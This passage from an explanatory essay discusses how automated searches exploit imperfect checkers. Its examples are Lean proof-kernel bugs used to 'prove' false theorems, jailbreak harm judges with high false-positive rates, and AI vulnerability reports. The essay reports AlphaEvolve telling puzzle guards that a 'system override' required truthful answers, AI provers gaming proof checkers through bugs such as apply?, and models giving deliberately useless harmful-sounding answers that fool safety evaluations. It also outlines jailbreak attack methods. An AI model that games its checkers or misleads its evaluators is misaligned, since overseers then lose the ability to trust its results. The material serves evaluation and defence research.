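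AlphaEvolve first tried simpler wording. It then told the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully, and it earned the full $110. Guards who followed the puzzle's rules would have ignored this. The checker had scored a correct strategy too low and then given full marks to an invalid one. False negatives can therefore lead to false positives in an adapting search, because the search has to exploit the checker to improve its score once valid strategies no longer raise it.

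### What AlphaEvolve found

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short of it for 8.

The improvements are credible because the researchers could usually check the final object more strictly than the search had. For example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. Rounding errors left tiny overlaps between the spheres, but once these were small enough, an exact arrangement provably existed nearby. In a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, the researchers estimated the volume of the best shape at 1.84 but claimed only the 1.81 they could prove. For some problems, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, so that rounding could not matter.

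Even an exact check of many cases does not prove a statement about all of them. In one problem, AlphaEvolve's sets of numbers seemed to beat an expected growth rate for primes up to about a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the numbers and would disappear for larger primes.

A statement about infinitely many cases needs a proof. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, and a second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

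### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, theorem statements and proofs. A program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Users rarely write out every step. They use *tactics*, which are programs that look for the steps, or have a language model write the proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust these helpers, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce.

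A proof may also depend on *axioms*, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms. Someone could cheat by adding the desired theorem as a new axiom, or by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in that list.

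If all goes well, the checker establishes that a particular statement follows from particular axioms. This can go wrong in three places:

- The kernel may accept an invalid step.
- The surrounding tools may report success for something the kernel never checked, or give a wrong result that the proof then relies on.
- The formal statement may not mean what its author intended.

A single error in the kernel can let someone "prove" every theorem, because any statement follows once the kernel accepts one contradiction. Ordinary mistakes almost never trigger such an error, so the false positive rate can be close to zero on honest proofs and 100% on adversarial ones.

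### Errors in the surrounding tools

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. The tactic `apply?`, which searches for a way to continue a proof, could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and Lean did not show its usual warning about `sorry`.

A search for proofs ran into this bug in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which shows an attempt by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at a problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The attempt looks like a standard proof by induction, but its main step is a series of fallbacks that ends in `apply?`. The file compiled, although nothing in it proved that step. An audit exposed the gap by inspecting the proof's axioms and testing whether it still compiled without `apply?`.

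Another weak point is a tactic called `native_decide`, which proves a statement by compiling a program and running it. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a flaw it had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the flaw, which involves a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte extract starting at an extremely large position, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same extract was both empty and not empty. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean showed its usual indications that a proof had been accepted.

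The kernel had not made an error, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report, but removing the mismatch entirely took five days.

Software that runs a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The proof about zlib did not cover Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and the test found a memory error there.

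### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes what happened next in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

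The error was in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its definition places it inside another type, as when a folder can contain a list of folders. The kernel generates a simpler helper definition for a nested type. If the type had a parameter that played no part in building its members, the helper definition omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. A user could derive a contradiction by putting something of the wrong kind there.

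Nobody writing ordinary Lean code would have run into this, because the *front end*, which translates source code for the kernel, does check those parameters. The disproof used a *metaprogram*, code that runs while Lean processes the file, to send the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, which Jeremy Chen had reported. The affected version was already a week out of date when Gopinathan filed his report. The disproof combined the two bugs by using an expression that Lean failed to inspect and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

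This weakens the case for using two checkers. Independent errors would rarely coincide by chance, but someone who searches both checkers for errors needs only one error in each and a way to combine them.

Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs that let users prove false statements, as the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

### Checking proofs from untrusted sources

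In their official guidance, Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommend checking them with a stricter procedure than opening the file and looking for errors.

Its main idea is a fixed challenge statement. As Rute (2025) proposed on the Lean community's forum, someone trustworthy states the theorem without a proof. An untrusted person or program supplies the proof, and a separate tool checks that it proves exactly the same theorem. This prevents the prover from substituting an easier theorem.

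SafeVerify, a community tool, was an early version of this. Rute explains that it compares the two statements, runs the proof through the kernel again and checks the axioms. Comparator is the official tool. According to Lean's instructions, it takes a challenge file, a solution file and a list of permitted axioms, and can also have nanoda check the proof. Comparator rejects the Trail of Bits proof when the list contains only the three standard axioms.

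A January 2026 exploit shows why it matters how a tool reads a proof. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, placed a negative number in memory where Lean expected a natural number, which can't be negative. The kernel then accepted that this number was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. Hanson derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction, and the proof's list of axioms contained nothing suspicious.

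SafeVerify accepted the proof because it loads Lean's compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator instead writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof failed. SafeVerify's author fixed the problem within six hours by detecting the unsafe definition that Hanson had used. Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, argued that similar exploits would keep appearing in any tool that loads compiled files from an untrusted source.

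Comparator cannot help when the error is in the kernel and survives being written out as text, as it did in the Collatz case. The remaining defence is to check the proof with another kernel, because if two kernels give different results, at least one has a bug. Lean's developers (2026) list several kernels besides the official one, including nanoda and lean4lean, and run a public site where anyone can submit a new one.

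The table shows what happened with six errors from 2026. According to Lean's release notes for 22 July, Patrick Hulin found the second with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, which the company's internal models had found. The September release notes describe them.

| Error | Accepted the false proof | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed number (January) | Official kernel, SafeVerify | Comparator |
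| Stray variable in a definition (July) | Official kernel | Comparator |
| Nested inductive types (July) | Official kernel, Comparator without nanoda, old nanoda | Current nanoda |
| Kernel's answers depended on earlier questions (September) | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| Missing check on extracting data from a proof (September) | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Overflow in a memory counter (September) | Official kernel | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |

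Neither alternative kernel would have caught every error on its own. Nanoda missed the fifth error, and lean4lean shared the third because its programmers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. A second checker helps less when it is similar to the first, as with the AI judges that made the same mistakes.

### Statements that do not say what their authors meant

None of these tools can check whether the theorem is the intended one. Suppose a theorem begins, "for every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3." No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. Rute mentions contradictory assumptions like these as a simple way for an AI-written proof to look convincing, though in December 2025 he considered such tricks rare.

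*AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of machine learning theory, reports three false or badly translated statements that several rounds of AI review missed. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve rises above the rectangle partway along. The AI agent kept leaving a `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites. A person eventually found counterexamples and saw that the statements themselves were wrong.

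The kernel helped somewhat here, since the agent could not finish a proof of a false statement. If a statement is true but weaker than intended, however, the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) measured both kinds of problem in proofs released by developers of AI provers. It ran 635 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B through the kernel and inspected the axioms. All 635 passed, and none contained `sorry`. Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs used `native_decide` and so failed a stricter test that does not allow proofs to rely on the compiler.

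The statements did worse. An automatic comparison with the original problems flagged 15.2% of the formal statements in one DeepSeek set as mismatched. The comparison measured how similar the two texts were in meaning, so it is a flawed checker too. Its overall mismatch rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts had found in another study, but the two methods could still flag different statements. Yang and colleagues also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were just the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

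A model whose released proofs are clean may still produce exploits when someone searches with it for long enough. The `apply?` exploit came from a smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model during a search that rewarded proofs for compiling.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a safety proof for a program is about a mathematical model of the program running. If a real computer behaves differently from the model, the program may be unsafe even though the theorem is still true. The memory error in the zlib experiment was an example.

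Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a proof. OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to understand the definitions those statements use. At the time of release, only AI agents had reviewed them.

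### Whether each exploit leaves the checker better

After the Collatz incident, Lean's developers looked for related problems. The August release notes list twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it. Five of the changes fixed bugs that could let a false proof through, including the two from July. Two of those five bugs also affected Comparator. One of the new fixes again concerned nested inductive types, so the first exploit had pointed to a weak part of the code. The September release fixed Selsam's three bugs and made the kernel check some of the definitions it generates itself, which should stop other errors of the same kind.

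A repair to a kernel is more dependable than one to an AI judge. The retrained judges in the previous section still accepted many inputs found by a new search. A kernel bug has a definite cause, and once programmers remove it, the exploit that used the bug stops working. Anyone can then recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel, so a false theorem accepted earlier need not stay accepted.

But each discovery also shows that AI searches can find such bugs. Between 22 July and 14 September, Lean's developers fixed eight bugs that could make it accept a false proof. Nobody has published how much searching it took to find them, so we can't tell whether the remaining ones are becoming harder to find. The benefit also depends on people reporting the bugs they find. If developers train a model on Lean's verdicts, the model may discover a bug and learn to exploit it routinely before anyone notices.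 *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available check for rewards in training.

These bugs give little reason to doubt the major proofs of 2026. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the theorem is short and mathematicians know exactly how it should be stated. Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow.

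The kernel exploits all required deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake in one of these projects is very unlikely to have triggered one. Deliberate evasion by an AI prover is a greater concern. Rerunning the proofs with Comparator and several up-to-date kernels makes such evasion much harder.

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether such evasion will fool experts. The one who expects it to wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. This specialist argues that training against proof checkers will produce models that exploit them, as training against other checkers has.

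The other bettor also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot them quickly. Most exploits need unusual code that is easy to search for, and a proof exported as text can be inspected in many ways without running anything the prover wrote. Lean, for example, rejects the bad definition from the Collatz disproof if someone writes it as ordinary source code. Both bettors worry about an exploit hidden in a very large proof, and this one admits having thought less about misleading statements, which no kernel can detect.

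## Searching for jailbreaks with an automated harm judge

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. No program can verify that a reply is harmful the way Lean verifies a proof, step by step, so researchers who test thousands of prompts rely on a *harm judge*. This is a language model or trained classifier that takes a request and a reply and checks whether the reply gives the harmful help requested.

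Most studies follow the same steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of harmful requests, often between 50 and a few hundred.
2. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts, and the target model replies to each of them, sometimes many times.
3. The judge accepts a reply if it considers the reply harmful, and rejects it otherwise.
4. A request counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one reply to it.

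The share of requests that count as successes is the *attack success rate*.

### How false successes add up

Suppose the target model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of its replies, independently of one another. The judge rejects all of *K* replies with probability (1 − *f*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

| Replies per request (*K*) | Chance of a false success with *f* = 0.01 |
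|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 400 | 98% |

With 100 replies per request, a study would report a success rate of about 63% against a perfectly safe model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula to argue that researchers need to test a judge on the whole procedure of choosing among many replies, not only on single replies.

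The increase is smaller if the errors cluster on certain requests. If the judge accepts every reply to one request in a hundred and makes no other mistakes, *f* is still 1% on average, but the false success rate stays at 1% however many replies the model gives. If the judge errs on 10% of replies to a tenth of the requests and makes no errors on the rest, the false success rate levels off at 10%.

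### Empty jailbreaks

Early judges often looked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every other reply as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that this had made many published attacks look far more effective than they were. One earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

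In the StrongREJECT study, people rated the harmfulness of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average. The study's own judge, also called StrongREJECT, uses a language model to assess whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Its average score was within 0.02 of the human average, and so was the average score from the classifier in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

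Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the empty replies. The jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to make the model's answers worse. The researchers saw this both with Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway, and with GPT-4o on harmless exam questions.

Picking the best of 37 jailbreaks separately for each request gave an average StrongREJECT score of at least 0.95 on each of the three models attacked. But StrongREJECT scores were used both to pick the best replies and to calculate the average, so a harmless reply with a mistakenly high score could be picked and raise the average.

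### People check the replies that a judge had flagged

By 2026, StrongREJECT was itself a common judge for long searches. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people check what such searches return. They took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used five attacks:

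- *Direct prompting* sends the unchanged request repeatedly.
- *Best-of-N* sends randomly altered copies of the request, up to 10,000 of them.
- *PAIR* has another language model rewrite the prompt.
- *GCG* searches for extra text that makes the target model more likely to agree.
- *GCG-REINFORCE* does the same but uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.

A version of StrongREJECT scored every reply. Replies that scored above 0.5 went to human labellers, who rated 6,642 of them from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

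They rated 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. Schwinn and colleagues give these as 78% and 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also notes that the number of replies falls with each rating from 1 upward. The three harmful ratings therefore cannot contain more than three fifths of the replies, which rules out 78%.

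StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was therefore about 22%, although it had matched human ratings well in 2024. The exact figure depends on how many replies came from each attack. Best-of-N can produce thousands of replies to one request, giving the judge many chances to make a mistake.

### What four other judges made of the same replies

Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other judges on the flagged replies: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They balanced the sample so that half the replies for each model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 replies and meant that random guessing would be right half the time.

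The judges did little better than that, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model. Changing the pass mark would not have helped much, because given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

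A second judge therefore adds little once StrongREJECT has accepted a reply. If the judge accepts a fraction *t* of harmful replies and *f* of harmless ones, its accuracy on a balanced sample is (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2, so at 57% accuracy *t* exceeds *f* by only 0.14. For example, a judge that accepted 57% of the harmful replies and 43% of the harmless ones would raise precision from 22% to about 27%.

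The filter removed the easy cases and kept the harmless replies that one judge had already mistaken for harmful ones, so judges with similar weaknesses were bound to do badly. The result therefore does not show that harm judges are no better than chance in general. If 9,000 of a model's 10,000 replies are plain refusals that every judge recognises, a judge that guesses on the other 1,000 is still right 95% of the time overall. The study also cannot show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it rejected.

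For an attack study, though, the flagged replies are what matter. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies. With this adjustment, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison.

This correction may lower Best-of-N's success rate too much. It suits a search that stops at the first flagged reply, but Best-of-N can collect many flagged replies to one request and succeeds if any of them is harmful. The corrected ranking of the attacks is therefore less certain than the finding that most of the flagged replies were harmless.

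Schwinn and colleagues saw no clear drift towards false positives with GCG-REINFORCE, even though it adapts to a judge's verdicts and a model trained by reinforcement learning can drift this way. During the searches, human ratings of the flagged replies stayed about level and judge scores did not rise consistently. The researchers suggest that these attacks mainly stop the model from refusing, without making its replies more harmful.

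### The same classifier on other samples

Two other studies tested the HarmBench classifier against human labels, with much better results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 replies from HarmBench's own validation set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used JailbreakQR, a set of 400 replies that includes refusals.

| Replies | Share harmful | Classifier's accuracy |
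|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | 45% | 90% |
| JailbreakQR (Mu) | about half | 88% |
| Flagged replies to direct prompting, two models (Schwinn and colleagues) | half | 45% and 58% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the difference must come mainly from the replies and how people labelled them. A paper that cites the 90% figure to support its own success rate is relying on a number measured on replies that nobody had selected for fooling a judge.

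Gao's figures imply that the classifier labeled 97% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones as harmful. At those rates, its precision falls quickly as harmful replies become rarer.

| Share of replies that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 45% (Gao's sample) | 84% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 6% |

The better a model resists an attack, the larger the share of false successes tends to be. The table exaggerates this somewhat, because a well-defended model gives more plain refusals, which the classifier is less likely to count as successes.

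Mu's other sample contains 330 replies by GPT-4o mini, with refusals left out. Of these, 73 are harmful, or 22%, the same share as among Schwinn and colleagues' flagged replies, but the judges did well on this sample. The best was JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores how well the reply answers each one. It was right 95% of the time, and its precision works out at 87%. A newer model given StrongREJECT's instructions was right 93% of the time, with a precision of about 81%. The simpler judge from JailbreakBench was right 86% of the time, but only 65% of the replies it accepted were harmful.

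Mu points out that each sample came from the developers of one of the judges, who may have shared assumptions about what counts as harmful. Even JADES accepted 3.9% of the harmless replies. If its errors were independent, a hundred harmless replies of this kind to the same request would produce at least one false success 98% of the time.

### Judges that miss harmful replies

Gao also used three small language models as judges, without special training, and they made the opposite mistake. The table shows the share of the 596 replies that each judge accepted, and that share multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the correction Schwinn and colleagues used.

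| Judge | Precision | Harmful replies it accepted | Replies accepted | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% | – |

The correction works for the classifier, whose errors are mostly false positives. It doesn't help with the Qwen judges, which accept few harmless replies but miss most of the harmful ones. Dividing by the share of harmful replies that a judge accepts would account for the harmful replies it misses. However, people would have to label a sample of rejected replies too, and the share may change from one attack to the next.

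Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found the same problem in November. Eight judges sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. When Llama-3.1-8B judged another 900 replies, from a different target model, it labelled none as compliance. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals, which both judges recognised.

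When they disagreed with the reference judge, three of the eight judges, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters, mostly labelled compliant replies as evasions. Bin Safi suggests they reacted to the style of a reply, such as a fictional setting, and overlooked its content. The reference judge was also too lenient towards the target. It found compliance in about 15–17% of the replies that people also labelled, while the people found it in 27–28%.

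A longer search usually makes up for false negatives, as Stroebl and colleagues argued for programs, but not if the judge never accepts a certain kind of harmful reply. A developer using such a judge could conclude that an unsafe model was safe. Bin Safi's remedy is to publish how many replies the judge put in each category, since a column with no replies marked as compliance is easy to notice.

### When more attempts find real failures

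A success rate that rises with the number of attempts can also reflect real failures by the target. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests to compare three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions. The targets were three small open models, two of them from 2023.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
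| Translation, three models | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Average of eight attacks, three models | 68% | 20% | 27% |
| No attack, 100 replies per request, Llama 2 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal, so a search for refusal phrases counted them as successful attacks.

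No judge was consistently the strictest. For an attack that sets requests in a fictional story, the classifier counted none of the requests as successes, while Qwen3 counted 37%.

In the last row, the researchers sent Llama 2 each request unchanged. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero according to all three judges, but with 100 replies it was 50% according to Qwen3. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the true rate at about 42%, so most of this increase was probably real. The 100% rate from the search for refusal phrases was mostly false.

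The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites prompts had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 replies per request, against 32% for the fictional story with one reply. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five replies, rewriting fell to 16% and the story rose to 66%. They also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal.

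### Replies that only sound harmful

In the examples so far, false positives arise because a model replies badly, but some models produce them more systematically. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2026, first posted in 2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found that some models answer harmful requests with content that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless. Of the judges they tested, every one that reads only the reply accepted such answers.

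They found no clear cause. Models from the same family differed unpredictably, though more capable models were better at it. Simple classifiers could reliably detect these answers from a model's internal activity, which helps developers and researchers who have access to that activity, but not someone who sees only the model's replies.

Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the effect on purpose. In *Training with Honeypots*, they trained models to prefer useless answers if their safeguards fail. In one example, a reply about writing hate mail recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges, including StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, classified it as harmful, but a human did not. After this training, attacks on Qwen3 8B produced fewer usable answers. The researchers also warn that current models usually give correct, usable harmful content once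 jailbroken.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses false positives to stop an attacker's search. When the target model refuses a request, the defender's system writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. It rewrites the reply until its own judge labels it harmful or the budget runs out. The defender is searching for a false positive, and hopes that the attacker's judge will also label the reply harmful and the attack will stop.

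In the best case, the defence lowered an attack's success rate from 94% to zero. An attack spread over several turns of conversation was harder to stop, and in one case its success rate fell only from 79% to 69%. The attacker and defender both used GPT-4.1-mini as their judge, which probably made the attacker easier to fool. The defence also does nothing when the model fails to recognise a request as harmful. An attacker who knows about the defence can keep searching after the first apparent success, though examining each decoy takes time.

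### What a false success costs

A researcher who counts successful attacks loses little when the judge wrongly counts a failure as a success, and may even benefit, since a higher success rate makes an attack look more impressive. But the judge's errors can hurt developers, who may spend months defending against an attack that mostly produces nonsense, or adopt a defence that only makes harmful replies harder for the judge to recognise.

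A *red team* looks for flaws so that a developer can fix them. At a precision of 22%, the team has to read between four and five flagged replies to find each harmful one, which is tedious but manageable. A false success may still be useful. If a model tries to comply but gives a useless answer, its safeguards have failed, and a more capable model might give a useful answer to the same prompt. Missing a real flaw is much worse, because the developer may release the model with it. A red team should therefore prefer a lenient judge and have people read the replies it accepts.

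For a real attacker, the consequences of a bad reply depend on what the reply is for. Someone who wants an abusive message can tell at once, by reading it, whether it will work. Someone who wants a working program can often test it by running it. Technical instructions for a physical process are harder to check, and following wrong ones may waste money and weeks of work, injure the attacker or attract attention.

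Herley's threshold gives a rough estimate of when acting on every flagged reply is worthwhile. At a precision of 22%, the gain from a success must be more than about 3.6 times the loss from a failure. Precision is probably lower for technical content, because Schwinn and colleagues' labels did not require the instructions to work.

False successes therefore hinder novices much more than experts. An expert needs less help from the model and can often tell when an answer is wrong, while a novice depends on the model and is least able to notice its mistakes. This offers some protection against novices, but a developer can't rely on it if, as Pandey and colleagues report, jailbroken models usually give correct answers.

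### Stricter counting, audits and panels

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before concluding that an attack has worked. If each reply has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful rises quickly with the number collected.

| Flagged replies to one request | Chance that at least one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
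| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 92% |

But if the model never gives a harmful reply to a certain request, all ten flagged replies are false positives. Collecting more flagged replies also takes a longer search. The method works best when the model sometimes answers the request, and someone still has to read the replies to find the harmful one.

Another option is to require success on many different requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Each reply has to pass three separate checks, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. On 600 human-labelled replies, these checks wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts. If such errors are independent, they will almost never add up to 75% of the requests. But a jailbreak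 could still pass if it produced the same misleading style of reply every time.

The strict checks also missed 23.6% of the replies that people considered successful. A jailbreak that always worked would therefore pass the checks on only about 76% of requests, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, the checks missed 33%, so such a jailbreak would usually fall short unless its replies were clearer than average. Finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

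Human audits are the most direct remedy. If people read 100 randomly chosen flagged replies and find 22 harmful, the true share is probably between 14% and 30%, a range narrow enough to expose a badly inflated success rate. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five ratings on each of their 1,361 replies, so most research teams could afford a small audit. The audited replies have to come from the same attack and model as the reported success rate, because the judge's precision varies so much between samples.

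Human raters also make mistakes. In Bin Safi's study, two raters chose the same category for 85% of the replies from one model and 79% from the other. The people who labelled replies for Timm and colleagues had experience attacking models but were not experts in chemistry or biology. They checked whether technical answers were specific and consistent, but not whether they were true, so a subtly false answer of the kind Panfilov and colleagues describe could pass.

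Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging the four judges' scores brought them no closer to the human ratings. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Their errors were therefore strongly correlated, like those of the AI judges of mathematical answers. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70% but left out more than half of the requests.

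### The classifier as a filter

Developers also run harm classifiers on live conversations and block the replies they flag. Here, accepting a reply means letting it through as safe, so the attacker searches for a harmful reply that the classifier labels harmless. The false positives that inflate a success rate matter less in this role because blocking useless nonsense does no harm, although blocking ordinary users' harmless conversations is still a problem.

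The HarmBench classifier missed 2.6% of the harmful replies in Gao's sample. If its misses were independent, an attacker who kept getting harmful replies from the model would get at least one past the classifier 23% of the time in 10 tries and 93% of the time in 100. A search that adapts to the classifier can do better. When Gao searched directly against it, 21 of 30 harmful replies it had correctly flagged got past it. As with the virus scanner, the attacker can see which replies get through but needs another check to tell whether their content is correct.

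Defenders can see repeated attempts, limit them and close accounts, which is not possible with a published benchmark. They can also combine safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them at once. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters for prompts and replies, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity.

Their results show how much safeguards differ. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each company's latest model. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $58 and $278 per jailbreak. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations, the numbers rose to 385 and 231. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be much more effective against well-defended models.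 The results therefore don't show how long these safeguards would withstand a determined search.

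## Searching for software flaws and broken ciphers

People who attack software or encryption can often recognise a success cheaply, by trying the attack on their own computer.

How much work it takes to check a result depends on what the search returns. A model may return only a *claim*, such as a written report that some code contains a security flaw. Someone then has to study the code to find out whether it is true. Or the model may return a *demonstration*, which other people can run or calculate for themselves. Examples are an input that crashes a program every time, a recovered secret key, and two numbers whose product is the number to be factored.

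### A hundred runs on the Linux kernel

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured how often a model's claims were right. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a flaw he had already found by hand. He asked o3 100 times to look for flaws of that type, each time telling it to report nothing rather than risk a false report.

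| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Report of the real flaw | 8 |
| Report of a flaw that did not exist | 28 |
| No flaw reported | 66 |

The numbers add up to 102, so Heelan probably miscounted or counted a run twice. About 22% of the reports were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

At 8% per run, 28 runs have a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They also produce about eight false reports.

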